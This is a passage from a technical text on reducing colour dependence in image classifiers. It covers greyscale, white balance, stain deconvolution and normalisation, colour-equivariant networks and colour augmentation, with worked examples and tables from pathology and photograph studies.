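When a test shows that a classifier depends on colour, a developer who knows how the colour changes can often use that knowledge to reduce the dependence. One way is preprocessing, or normalisation, which transforms every input, in training and in use, so that the surface condition no longer varies. Another is to leave the images unchanged and design a network whose answer stays the same when the colours change. Both approaches require a correct assumption about what changes in the target, but no data from it.

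### Greyscale

The crudest remedy is to convert the image to greyscale, which discards colour. A common formula for the grey value of a pixel is $0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, which gives green the most weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it. Greyscale conversion assumes that colour adds no information about the class beyond what brightness provides.

Classifiers lose little accuracy without colour for many everyday objects. In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared residual networks trained on colour and greyscale versions of six photograph collections. The error rates never differed by much more than one percentage point, and the greyscale networks did slightly better on car models and pet breeds.

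Converting an image to greyscale removes hue but keeps brightness, so a dimmer lamp or a darker stain still changes the image. The conversion formula can also turn a difference in hue into one in brightness. It gives a pure red pixel a value of 0.30 and a pure green one 0.59, so a network could still distinguish the red digits in Colored MNIST from the green ones. Weighting the colour channels equally would give pure red and pure green the same value.

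The conversion can also make different things look the same. A bluish pixel from a cell nucleus, with channel values of 0.47, 0.45 and 0.72, has a grey value of 0.49. So does a pink pixel from the surrounding cytoplasm with values of 0.89, 0.21 and 0.84. After conversion, a network has to distinguish the two by shape and texture.

### White balance

White balance is meant to remove the colour of the light and keep the colours of the objects. It usually relies on the camera model from the red-ball example (the strength of the light times the share reflected). Funt and Zhu (2022), in *Laplacian of Logarithm as Illuminant-Invariant Input Space*, note that the model is exact only for sensors that each respond to a single wavelength.

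Under this model, dividing each channel by the strength of the light recovers the surface's own colour. But the software has only the image, so it must estimate the light. The grey-world method assumes that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey, so any tint in the average must come from the light.

Under the bluish light, the red ball had readings of 0.16, 0.06 and 0.10, and the sorting machine missed it. The grey-world method corrects that pixel in three steps:

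1. Average each channel over the whole image. If the surfaces in the scene reflect half of each colour on average, the averages are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50.
2. Divide the overall average, 0.30, by each of these. The scaling factors are 3, 1 and 0.6.
3. Multiply the pixel's readings by the factors, which gives 0.48, 0.06 and 0.06.

Red now makes up 80% of the total, as it did under white light, and the machine picks out the ball.

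A green meadow breaks the assumption that a scene's average colour is grey. Suppose the light is white and the meadow reflects 20% of red light, 50% of green and 20% of blue. The average across the three channels is 30%, so the method multiplies them by 1.5, 0.6 and 1.5, which turns the grass grey. A white patch on a cow, with readings of 0.8 in every channel, becomes 1.2, 0.48 and 1.2, which is magenta. On a beach with channel averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the same patch would turn pale blue. The method has made the cow's colour depend on the background, a link that a developer wants to remove.

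Real cameras have this problem too. Funt and Zhu show a picture stitched from three photographs. Three identical cameras took them at the same moment with the same white-balance algorithm, but the colours don't match where the photographs meet, because each camera had a slightly different view and so estimated the light differently.

Scaling the channels also works poorly on finished photographs, because a camera adjusts the white balance first and then changes the contrast, hue and saturation in ways that mix the channels. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) found scaling inadequate and instead computed each new channel from nine terms: the three original channels, their squares and the products of each pair. Their software chooses the coefficients by finding photographs with similar colours in a collection where the right correction is known.

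#### Correcting the error or training on it

To measure how wrong white balance affects classifiers, Afifi and Brown simulated ten renderings of nearly every ImageNet validation photograph, using five colour temperatures and two camera styles. The accuracy of six networks trained on ordinary photographs fell by 10 to 11 percentage points.

They then compared correction with augmentation, which here meant adding copies of the training images with simulated white-balance errors. For the fairest test, they took 518 raw photographs of objects from the CIFAR-10 classes and rendered them as a camera would, with both right and wrong settings. The table gives the accuracy of SmallNet, a network they trained from scratch, and AlexNet, which they adapted from an existing model.

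| Network | Training images | Camera's automatic setting | Wrong setting | Wrong setting, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNet | Original | 46.7% | 40.4% | 46.1% |
| SmallNet | Corrected | 49.6% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| SmallNet | Augmented | 49.4% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| AlexNet | Original | 79.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| AlexNet | Corrected | 78.4% | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| AlexNet | Augmented | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

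Correcting only the test images recovered most of the lost accuracy. Correcting the training images as well brought the networks to 49.2% and 78.4%, compared with 49.6% and 78.8% for augmentation alone. The two remedies were about equally good, since a difference of 0.4 points means little when all the test images come from 518 photographs. Combining them did not help, because correcting the test images slightly lowered the accuracy of the augmented networks.

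With augmentation, the developer does not have to correct every image when the classifier is in use. In another test, however, augmentation lowered AlexNet's accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 photographs from 76.8% to 73.5%. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the augmented ones trained less on each original image.

#### Ratios between neighbouring pixels

Funt and Zhu avoid estimating the light. Suppose two neighbouring surfaces reflect 80% and 40% of red light. Their red readings are 0.8 and 0.4 under white light, and 0.16 and 0.08 under the bluish light. The ratio is 2 under both lights because the strength of the light cancels out.

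Their method takes the logarithm of every reading, which turns ratios into differences. For each pixel, it then adds the values of the four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The network receives the result in place of the photograph. The method assumes only that the light is nearly the same across neighbouring pixels, an assumption that fails at the edge of a sharp shadow. It also discards absolute colour, so a picture filled with any single colour becomes all zeros.

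On ImageNet, simulated changes of light lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 68.7%. With the new input, accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 75.4%. This is unsurprising because the simulation used the same model of light as the method. A harder test used 2,700 pairs of real photographs, one of each pair taken with only a flash and the other in the existing light. When trained on the flash photographs and tested on the others, the ordinary network was 67.7% accurate and the one with the new input was 73.7% accurate. Both were about 77% accurate on flash photographs not used in training, so the new input prevented more than half of the drop in accuracy.

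### Separating the stains

White balance treats a colour change as a change in lighting. On a tissue slide, most of the colour comes from two dyes that absorb light, and a laboratory may use more of one and less of the other. Correcting for this requires estimating how much of each dye every pixel contains.

The Beer-Lambert law makes such an estimate possible. If one layer of dye lets half the light through, two layers let a quarter through, so brightness is not proportional to the amount of dye. Its logarithm is. Ruifrok and Johnston (2001), in *Quantification of histochemical staining by color deconvolution*, define the optical density of a channel as

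$$OD = -\log_{10}\frac{I}{I_0} = A\,c,$$

where $I_0$ is the light entering the slide, $I$ the light that passes through, $A$ the amount of dye and $c$ how strongly the dye absorbs that colour. Where two dyes overlap, their optical densities add up.

A dye's stain vector lists its absorption of red, green and blue light, scaled to a length of 1. Ruifrok and Johnston measured these vectors on slides stained with only one dye and obtained (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) for haematoxylin and (0.07, 0.99, 0.11) for eosin.

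Take a purple pixel with channel values of 99, 49 and 158, on a scale where clear glass is 255. Its optical densities are 0.411, 0.716 and 0.208. If $h$ and $e$ are the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin, the red and green channels give two equations:

$$0.65h + 0.07e = 0.411, \qquad 0.70h + 0.99e = 0.716.$$

The solution is $h \approx 0.60$ and $e \approx 0.30$. With these amounts, the optical density in the blue channel should be $0.29 \times 0.60 + 0.11 \times 0.30 = 0.207$, which matches the measured value. On real slides the match is rarely this good, so programs usually add a third vector for whatever the two dyes don't explain.

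To normalise the slide, the program rebuilds the pixel using the stain of a reference slide, called the template. Suppose the template has 1.5 times as much haematoxylin and 0.8 times as much eosin, with stain vectors of (0.55, 0.78, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.98, 0.17). The pixel's stain amounts become 0.90 and 0.24. Multiplying each amount by its new vector and adding the results gives optical densities of 0.519, 0.937 and 0.311, which correspond to channel values of 77, 29 and 125. The pixel is now a darker purple, and the tissue structure is unchanged.

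The law assumes that the dyes only absorb light. In *Colour_Deconvolution 2*, the manual for a program that uses this method, Landini adds that no dye should be neutral grey and that the background should be white or grey.

#### Finding the stain vectors of each slide

Laboratories cannot restain old slides with one dye at a time, and the same dye varies between manufacturers. Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues (2009), in *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis*, therefore estimate the vectors from the finished slide. Their method, now known as Macenko normalisation, has these steps:

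1. Convert every pixel to optical densities and discard nearly clear pixels (those below 0.15).
2. Find the plane through the origin that best fits the remaining points. If every pixel is a mixture of two dyes, all the points lie close to this plane.
3. Measure the direction of each point within the plane. The points form a fan, with the purest haematoxylin at one edge and the purest eosin at the other.
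4. Take the 1st and 99th percentiles of the directions as the stain vectors, because the most extreme points may be noise.
5. Calculate the amount of each dye in every pixel, and rescale so that the 99th percentile of each dye is the same on all slides.

The fourth step assumes that the slide has some nearly pure pixels of each dye. The last step assumes that any difference between slides' most heavily stained pixels comes from the laboratory. But tumour nuclei often stain darker than healthy ones because they contain more DNA. If the 99th percentile for haematoxylin is 1.5 on a tumour slide and 1.0 on a healthy one from the same laboratory, rescaling removes a real sign of disease.

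Rescaling the dyes separately also changes their ratio. In the worked pixel, the ratio of haematoxylin to eosin rose from 2 to 3.75. Ruifrok and Johnston point out that this ratio in the cytoplasm indicates whether the cytoplasm attracts basic or acidic dyes, so it reflects the cell as well as the laboratory.

An older method by Reinhard and colleagues adjusts the image's colours so that their mean and standard deviation match those of the template, without separating the dyes. It has the same weakness as the grey-world method. A slide full of densely packed nuclei really is bluer than average, and matching the mean makes it pinker.

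A badly chosen template can amplify noise. Suppose a faint slide needs six times as much dye to match a very dark template. In one channel, a pixel with an optical density of 0.1 has a brightness of about 203, and a scanner error of 3 levels is 1.5% of that. After the correction, the optical density is 0.6 and the brightness is 64, but the error grows to about 6 levels, or 9%. A template averaged over many images is safer than one taken from a single slide.

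Colours that neither dye produces are another problem. In Macenko and colleagues' slides of melanomas and moles, some of the brown pigment fell outside the plane of the two dyes, so a program that drops everything outside the plane also drops part of the pigment. In their staining simulations, Schoenpflug and colleagues shrank this leftover component to a hundredth of its size.

### Learned normalisation

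A neural network can learn the correction instead. Earlier networks of this kind learned to repaint slides in another laboratory's colours, but nothing in their training directly required them to leave the tissue unchanged. Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026), in *SemaNorm*, added such a requirement. They distort the stain of an image at random and train a small network to recover the original. The training loss has three parts:

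- the difference between the recovered image and the original, pixel by pixel
- the difference between the two images' representations in a pathology foundation model
- the difference between the maps of nuclei that another network finds in the two images

The random distortion is essential. Without it, the network could get a perfect score by copying its input, and it would then correct nothing.

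To measure the benefit, Chattoraj and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on Camelyon17 images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth. To measure how much normalisation changed the tissue shown in the images, they located the nuclei in a separate set of bowel cancer images before and after normalisation.

| Normalisation | Accuracy at the new hospital | Nuclei found again | Typical displacement of nuclei |
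|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | – | – |
| Reinhard | 83.2% | 84% | 5.1 pixels |
| Macenko | 85.7% | 88% | 2.4 pixels |
| SemaNorm | 91.6% | 94% | 1.7 pixels |

The two older methods change only colours, so they cannot have moved any nuclei, but they changed the image enough that the nucleus-detection program produced different results. A classifier could be affected in the same way. Chattoraj and colleagues deliberately chose a stain-sensitive classifier, so other classifiers may gain less. They did not compare SemaNorm with other learned methods or with colour augmentation, which Tellez and colleagues had earlier found more important than normalisation.

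#### Normalising the representation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Histopathology Image Normalization via Latent Manifold Compaction*, do not produce a corrected image at all. They normalise the latent representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image and a classifier then uses. The training needs only unlabelled slides from one hospital:

1. Separate the two dyes in an image and multiply the amount of each by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. Do this twice to get two versions of the same tissue.
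2. Pass both versions through a network, the encoder, that turns each into 192 numbers.
3. Adjust the encoder so that both versions give nearly the same numbers.

An encoder could satisfy the third step by giving every image the same output, so the loss also has to reward informative outputs. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, over a batch of images, between number $i$ from the first version and number $j$ from the second. The loss is

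$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + 0.005\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first term is small when each number agrees between the two versions. The second is small when different numbers carry different information.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on prostate biopsies and tested it on tissue from surgically removed prostates, which had been processed through a different clinical workflow. Without normalisation, the classifier put almost everything into one class, and its accuracy over six tissue classes was 10.8%. Accuracy rose to 25.4% with Macenko normalisation and 29.1% with StainFuser (a learned method that produces images). The new method reached 45.7%, which is still far too low for clinical use.

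The method covers only the changes that its first step simulates. It varies the amounts of the dyes but not their colours, and it does not simulate blur or differences in how laboratories cut and preserve tissue.

### Networks with colour built in

A network is equivariant to a change in its input if its output changes in a matching, predictable way. Convolutional layers are equivariant to position, because moving a cat ten pixels to the right in an image moves the layers' response to the cat by the same distance. Yang and colleagues built networks that are also equivariant to changes in colour.

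Hue suits this approach because it is an angle on the colour wheel. Rotations of the wheel form a group, which means that any two of them combine into another rotation and that each can be undone. A network with four hue steps works as follows:

1. It makes four copies of the image, with the hue rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
2. It applies the same filters to every copy and combines the results by group convolution.
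3. After the last layer, it pools the results from the four copies, for example by keeping the largest.

Suppose a filter gives responses of 5, 1, 2 and 0 on the four copies. If the input's hue is rotated by 90 degrees, the network makes the same four copies in a different order, and the responses become 1, 2, 0 and 5. The largest is still 5, so the pooled output does not change.

Between the first and last steps, group convolution keeps the order of the responses meaningful. For one channel it is

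$$[f * \psi](a) = \sum_{b} f(b)\,\psi(b^{-1}a),$$

where $f(b)$ is the response for rotation $b$ and $\psi$ is the filter. For hue, $b^{-1}a$ is the angle from $b$ to $a$, so a weight depends only on how far apart two rotations are. For example, a filter that subtracts the next response from each one turns 5, 1, 2, 0 into 4, −1, 2, −5. It turns the reordered responses 1, 2, 0, 5 into −1, 2, −5, 4, which are the same results moved one place.

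Unlike converting images to greyscale, this design keeps colour differences within an image. The network can still use the contrast between a red berry and a green leaf, although rotating both hues by the same amount doesn't change its output.

#### Saturation and luminance

Saturation (how vivid a colour is) and luminance (how light it is) are harder because they have a minimum and a maximum. An earlier network by some of the same researchers shifted saturation up or down and cut off values beyond the limits. On a scale from 0 to 1, raising a saturation of 0.8 by 0.5 gives 1 after the cut-off, and lowering it by the same amount then gives 0.5 instead of 0.8. Because the shift cannot be undone, such shifts do not form a group, and the network was only approximately equivariant.

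Yang and colleagues solve this by placing the scale on a circle, so that a saturation $s$ corresponds to an angle $\theta$ with $s = 0.5 + 0.5\sin\theta$. As the angle increases, saturation rises to 1, falls to 0 and rises again, so no rotation takes it out of range. For example, a saturation of 0.75 corresponds to 30 degrees. Rotating by 90 degrees at a time gives copies with saturations of 0.75, 0.93, 0.25 and 0.07, and a fourth rotation returns to 0.75. The average equivariance error for saturation was 0.445 in the earlier network and about 0.000005 in the new one.

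The new network is exactly equivariant to rotations of this circle, but an ordinary loss of saturation is not such a rotation. Lowering every saturation by 0.5 moves 0.75 to 0.25, which is half a turn, but moves 1 to 0.5, which is a quarter turn. The mathematics therefore does not guarantee that the network will handle a faded photograph.

#### Results on artificial images

Every scene in 3D Shapes has an object, a floor and a background, each in one of ten hues. Yang and colleagues trained networks to classify scenes in which all three had warm hues. They then tested the networks on scenes where all three had cold hues and on scenes where only the object did.

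| Network | Error, warm hues | Error, all hues cold | Error, only object cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 0% | 51.25% | 26.66% |
| Equivariant, three hue steps | 0% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Equivariant, four hue steps | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This test suits the design well. The ten hues are evenly spaced, so rotating the warm ones by 180 degrees gives the cold ones, and the four-step network has that rotation built in. The last column is more impressive, because changing only the object's hue does not rotate the hues of the whole image. The researchers' earlier network did equally well on all three tests, as both networks handle hue in the same way.

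The advantage of the circle appeared when hue, saturation and luminance all shifted at once, with errors of 55.4% for the standard network, 9.8% for the earlier network and 0% for the new one. Real lighting was harder to handle. On photographs of toys taken in medium light, a standard network had an error of 8%, which rose to 38% in dim light and 34% in bright light. The best equivariant network had errors of 11% in dim light and 24% in bright light.

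#### Results on tissue

On Camelyon17, Yang and colleagues trained networks of about the same size on three hospitals and tested them on another:

| Network | Error at the new hospital | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 28.9% | 7.6 |
| Hue | 27.5% | 3.4 |
| Luminance | 21.9% | 2.3 |
| Saturation | 12.1% | 2.2 |
| Hue and saturation | 21.0% | 6.8 |
| Saturation and luminance | 16.7% | 5.4 |
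| All three | 20.0% | 1.3 |

Equivariance to hue hardly helped, while equivariance to saturation cut the error by more than half. The researchers attribute this to differences in saturation between the hospitals' images. A developer should therefore measure which property of colour varies before choosing which equivariance to build into the network. These results aren't directly comparable with SemaNorm's, because the two studies tested on different hospitals and used different networks.

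Adding hue to saturation made the results worse. More copies require more calculations, and the researchers gave networks with more copies fewer filters to keep all the networks the same size. They studied this trade-off with coloured digits, training on hues from 0 to 120 degrees and testing on the rest of the colour wheel. The error was lowest, at 2.0%, with four hue steps and rose to 9.2% with twenty.

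The copies also take time and memory. A network with four steps each for hue, saturation and luminance handles 64 combinations. It needed 32 times as much memory in training as a network with one copy and ran at about a twelfth of the speed.

#### When colour matters

Ignoring overall hue helps when an object can be any colour. On a set of car photographs in their original colours, hue equivariance lowered the error from 25.4% to 20.4%, but on CIFAR-100, whose classes include fruit, flowers and animals, it raised the error from 32.0% to 34.7%.

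Results were also uneven on photographs with saturation lowered by 0.5. Saturation equivariance reduced the error from 56.3% to 42.2% on a collection of 101 kinds of object, but raised it from 37.3% to 42.9% on the cars. This may be partly because lowering the saturation is not a single rotation of the circle.

### Hospital signatures that survive normalisation

Hospitals' slides differ in more than colour. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify which hospital had supplied a slide. They used slides of six cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. The average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. It stayed above 0.85 with every normalisation method they tried, including greyscale, which reduced it most.

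One reason is that normalisation barely affected differences in texture, such as how evenly brightness varies between neighbouring pixels. File compression may also leave traces. Howard and colleagues advise against normalising texture, because it is closely tied to the biology of the tumour. They also suspect that converting images to greyscale discards useful biological information.

Some of the signature could reflect real differences between patients. To rule this out, the researchers took slides from 69 patients at one hospital and artificially changed the stain on 23 of them. A network identified the changed slides perfectly. Greyscale, the most effective method, reduced the AUC only to 0.934, so normalisation did not fully remove even a pure stain difference.

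A hospital's signature that survives normalisation does harm only if the classifier uses it. Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 56 characteristics of tumours and patients that had seemed predictable in ordinary tests. When no hospital supplied slides for both training and testing, 20 of the 56 (36%) were no longer predictable. With Macenko normalisation, the share was 17.5%. The networks could still have identified the hospital from its signature, but they seem to have relied on that signature less.

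Foundation models have not solved the problem. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested the representations from nine of them. After normalisation, a linear classifier could still identify the right hospital from among five with over 80% accuracy for most models, and from between two with over 97% accuracy.

They also built a tissue version of Colored MNIST. All the tumour images in training came from one Dutch hospital and all the healthy ones from another, and the test set reversed this. Accuracy was over 90% with balanced training data but below chance with this split. Reinhard and Macenko normalisation raised it, but it remained below chance.

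With less extreme data, normalisation may make little difference to a foundation model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, found that Macenko normalisation slightly improved some results at new hospitals and slightly worsened others. But *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) tested three foundation models under three new conditions and found that the effect of normalisation on accuracy ranged from a gain of 12 percentage points to a loss of 13.

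One possible reason for the losses is that normalisation removes useful information along with the stain. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) reports that Macenko normalisation made the representations less specific to individual slides in every model tested. It also made them less specific to the disease, though by a smaller amount.

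## Augmenting the training data

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, each with its original label, to widen the range of colours that reach a classifier, whereas normalisation narrows that range. Training programs usually alter each image afresh every time the network trains on it instead of storing the copies, so one slide can appear in many different shades.

Recolouring the training data can help both when a colour was missing from the data and when it was correlated with the label, but the two cases need different amounts and kinds of recolouring.

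### Supplying missing colours

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, describe the first case in terms of sets. Let $\phi_{\text{train}}$ be the range of colours in the training images and $\phi_{\text{test}}$ the range in the target. Augmentation should produce a range $\phi_{\text{augment}}$ that contains both:

$$\phi_{\text{augment}} \supseteq \phi_{\text{train}} \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_{\text{augment}} \supseteq \phi_{\text{test}}.$$

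Suppose the amount of eosin in one laboratory's slides ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 units, and a new laboratory uses 1.25. Multiplying the training amounts by random factors between 0.95 and 1.05 widens the range to about 0.86–1.16, which still excludes the new laboratory. Factors between 0.8 and 1.2 widen it to 0.72–1.32, which includes it. Developers who have no slides from the new laboratory cannot check whether the widened range includes it, so they usually choose a generous range of factors.

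Only a few of the augmented copies need to resemble the target. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over a picture. When they tested the networks on impulse noise, the error stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it, probably because networks can memorise rare examples.

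### Breaking the link between colour and label

In Colored MNIST, both colours already occur in training, so there is nothing to supply. The problem is that colour predicts the recorded label 85% of the time and shape only 75%. Suppose a developer picks a share $a$ of the images at random and recolours each one red or green by tossing a coin. Colour then agrees with the label for half of the recoloured images and 85% of the others:

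$$0.85(1-a) + 0.5a = 0.85 - 0.35a.$$

Shape becomes the better rule once colour's accuracy falls below 0.75, which happens when $a$ exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. In general, if colour is right with probability $c$ before augmentation and shape with probability $s$, the threshold for $a$ is $(c-s)/(c-0.5)$. For the training set in which colour is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 37.5%.

Once the developer recolours more than 29% of the images, the ideal network's answer follows shape, but its confidence still depends on colour. With half of the images recoloured, colour still agrees with the label 67.5% of the time, so the network would be 86% confident when colour agrees with shape and 59% confident when it does not. The confidence stops depending on colour only when the developer recolours every image, so there is no reason to stop at 29% if colour is irrelevant.

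Recolouring also helps in tasks where shape always matches the label but the network still learns colour first. If colour conflicts with the label in 1% of the images, giving a fifth of all images a random colour raises that share to about 11%. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's single-neuron model, the intended feature would then grow more than four times as fast. Unlike repeating the few conflicting images, recolouring turns badly written digits from the majority into conflicting examples, so it reduces the geometric skew as well as the statistical one.

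Most colour augmentation is less drastic than tossing a coin and only shifts an image's existing colours a little. Suppose most tumour slides come from a hospital that uses 1.3 units of eosin and most healthy ones from a hospital that uses 1.0. If each image's eosin is multiplied by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, the two hospitals' ranges don't overlap, so the amount of eosin still identifies the hospital every time. Factors between 0.8 and 1.2 give overlapping ranges of 1.04–1.56 and 0.80–1.20, but eosin alone still identifies the hospital for 69% of the first hospital's images and 60% of the second's. A range wide enough to include a new laboratory may therefore leave much of the correlation between colour and diagnosis in place.

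### Augmentation compared with stain normalisation

Tellez and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of the two remedies in pathology. They trained 760 networks from scratch on four tasks: finding dividing cells in breast tissue, finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, finding epithelial cells in the prostate, and sorting colorectal tissue into nine classes. All the training slides came from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Eight of the nine external test sets came from elsewhere, and the ninth contained Radboud slides that had been stained and scanned differently.

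The augmentations built on one another. The simplest only rotated and mirrored the images. The second also changed scale and shape and added noise and blur, and the third also changed brightness and contrast. The colour augmentations included all these changes and came in two kinds, each with a light and a strong version. One kind shifted hue and saturation, while the other separated the two dyes, changed the amount of each at random and recombined them. The researchers paired the augmentations with no normalisation, greyscale, two classical methods (including Macenko's) and two neural networks, which made 38 combinations. They trained a classifier five times per task with each combination.

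The table gives the AUC on three of the external sets and each combination's position in the overall ranking.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Lymph nodes | Prostate | Colorectal | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rotation and mirroring | 0.406 | 0.624 | 0.556 | 37.6 |
| None | Up to brightness and contrast | 0.177 | 0.704 | 0.684 | 36.2 |
| None | Light stain changes | 0.968 | 0.879 | 0.973 | 1.2 |
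| Greyscale | Up to brightness and contrast | 0.961 | 0.851 | 0.972 | 12.2 |
| Macenko | Rotation and mirroring | 0.902 | 0.791 | 0.903 | 32.8 |
| Macenko | Strong hue and saturation changes | 0.943 | 0.867 | 0.961 | 13.9 |
| Neural network | Light hue and saturation changes | 0.965 | 0.872 | 0.980 | 3.9 |

Light stain augmentation without any normalisation was the best method overall. On the colorectal set, it raised the AUC from 0.556, close to chance, to 0.973. Some of that gain came from the other changes applied with it, but using only the changes up to brightness and contrast, without the stain changes, gave an AUC of just 0.684. An AUC of 0.177 on the lymph nodes is worse than chance, because the networks scored the healthy image higher than the tumour image in 82% of pairs.

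Macenko normalisation helped networks that had no colour augmentation. But neither classical method, even with its best augmentation, ranked above greyscale with varied brightness and contrast. The neural network in the last row, which had learned to undo random recolouring, came close to the best result. Normalising one large slide took between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours, depending on the method, whereas augmentation adds no work after training. On new slides from Radboud, colour augmentation lowered performance by less than 1% on average.

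In the ranking by Tellez and colleagues, whether strong or light colour augmentation worked better without normalisation depended on the type. Strong changes of hue and saturation ranked 4.7 and light ones 17.4 (lower is better), but light stain changes ranked 1.2 and strong ones 8.1. Tellez and colleagues still concluded that type and strength make little difference. They recommend strong augmentation when there is no normalisation, although their best combination used light augmentation.

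Each network was trained on slides from one centre, so the experiment mainly tested whether augmentation can supply colours missing from the training data. It provides less evidence about whether augmentation helps when a hospital's stain is correlated with the diagnosis.

### Frozen encoders

Pathology software has changed since 2019. A whole slide can contain billions of pixels, so developers now usually cut it into thousands of patches and pass each one through an encoder, a large pretrained network with frozen weights. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Developers train only a small network that combines the vectors into one answer for the slide.

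This means image augmentation takes a lot of computation. Without augmentation, the encoder processes each patch once and the developer reuses the vectors throughout training. Preparing 20 recoloured versions of a slide with 5,000 patches takes 100,000 passes through the encoder.

Augmenting pathology images may be unnecessary. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification*, trained more than 10,000 models with 14 encoders on nine tasks and tested them on patients from outside the training collections. Leaving out both stain normalisation and augmentation did not make the results worse, and the choice of encoder affected them most. With one of the best pathology encoders, the vectors of patches mostly stayed among those of the same tissue type after stain normalisation.

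Wölflein and colleagues limit their conclusion to classifying whole slides. Kömen and colleagues found that classifiers built on such encoders remain vulnerable when diagnosis is correlated with hospital in the training data.

Altering the feature vectors instead of the images takes less computation. In *MixUp-MIL* (2023), adding random noise to a slide's vectors, or using a random selection of them, did not clearly improve accuracy on 80 thyroid slides. Nobody knows which change to a vector corresponds to, say, more eosin, so random noise may not resemble any real difference between laboratories.

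### Choosing what to vary

Mintun and colleagues measured how closely an augmentation must resemble the change it is meant to protect against. They described each transformation $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained on ordinary pictures. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a type of corruption, such as blur or fog, is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\,\bigl\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\bigr\|,$$

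where $A$ is a large sample of the scheme's transformations and $c$ ranges over examples of the corruption. The formula takes the minimum, not the average, because a few similar copies can be enough.

One study trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic transformations, and tested them on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the distance from augmented to corrupted images was above 0.6. For brightness, the correlation was weak. A scheme could resemble a corruption without including it. Some schemes overlaid shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like motion blur, and these protected against motion blur although none of them contained it.

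Researchers often judge an augmentation by a standard set of corruptions, but it may score well only because it resembles that set. When Mintun and colleagues tested several published schemes on new corruptions chosen to be unlike the standard ones, the benefits shrank considerably, though some schemes remained better than no augmentation. For tissue images, a developer can avoid some guesswork by measuring the range of colours in real stains, as Schoenpflug and colleagues did for their simulations, and drawing the training colours from that range.

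#### Targeted augmentation

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) examines which properties a developer should randomise when some differences between conditions are useful. In wildlife photographs, the exact arrangement of trees identifies the camera but is irrelevant to identifying the animal. The background also shows the habitat, however, which helps to identify a blurred animal, since wild elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests.

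A generic augmentation, such as mirroring, changes properties that vary in the same way under all conditions. A domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that differs between conditions, including the habitat. A targeted augmentation randomises the irrelevant differences and keeps the useful ones.

Gao and colleagues compared the three in a linear model with $D$ training conditions and unlimited data from each. Let $p$ be the number of features that differ between conditions, and let $K$ be the extra error of a model that ignores all of them, compared with the best possible model. They proved that the expected extra error is

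- at least $K(1 - D/p)$ with no augmentation or a generic one, if $D$ is less than $p$
- exactly $K$ with a domain-invariant augmentation, however many conditions there are
- at most a constant multiple of $\ln D / D$ with a targeted augmentation, once $D$ is large enough compared with the number of useful features

The simulations used five useful features and 500 irrelevant ones. With 250 training conditions, the formulas give an extra error of at least $0.50K$ without augmentation and at most about $0.034K$ with targeted augmentation. More images from the same conditions would not remove this difference. When there are fewer conditions than features, a model can recognise each training condition by its irrelevant features and infer the useful ones from them, but this inference fails in a new place.

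For the wildlife photographs, the researchers cut out each animal and pasted it onto other backgrounds, but only those from cameras that had also recorded its species. For the bird recordings, they pasted calls onto other recordings from the same region. The table shows macro F1 for new cameras and microphones. This score combines missed and false identifications for each species, then averages over the species.

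| Augmentation | Wildlife photographs | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Paste onto any background | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Paste onto a suitable background | 36.5% | 37.8% |

Destroying the habitat information cost 1.8 points for the photographs and 4.1 for the bird calls, but even careless pasting was better than none.

The gain was largest for tissue images. On Camelyon17, random changes to the two dyes raised accuracy at a new hospital to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the generic augmentations and other training methods tested. The stain was correlated with the label in the training data, so stain augmentation can also help when the problem isn't simply that colours are missing from that data.

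Augmentation adds less when the pretrained model is already strong. When Gao and colleagues adapted a large version of CLIP to the same tissue images, the model reached 96.0% at the new hospital without augmentation and 97.1% with it.

### Generated images

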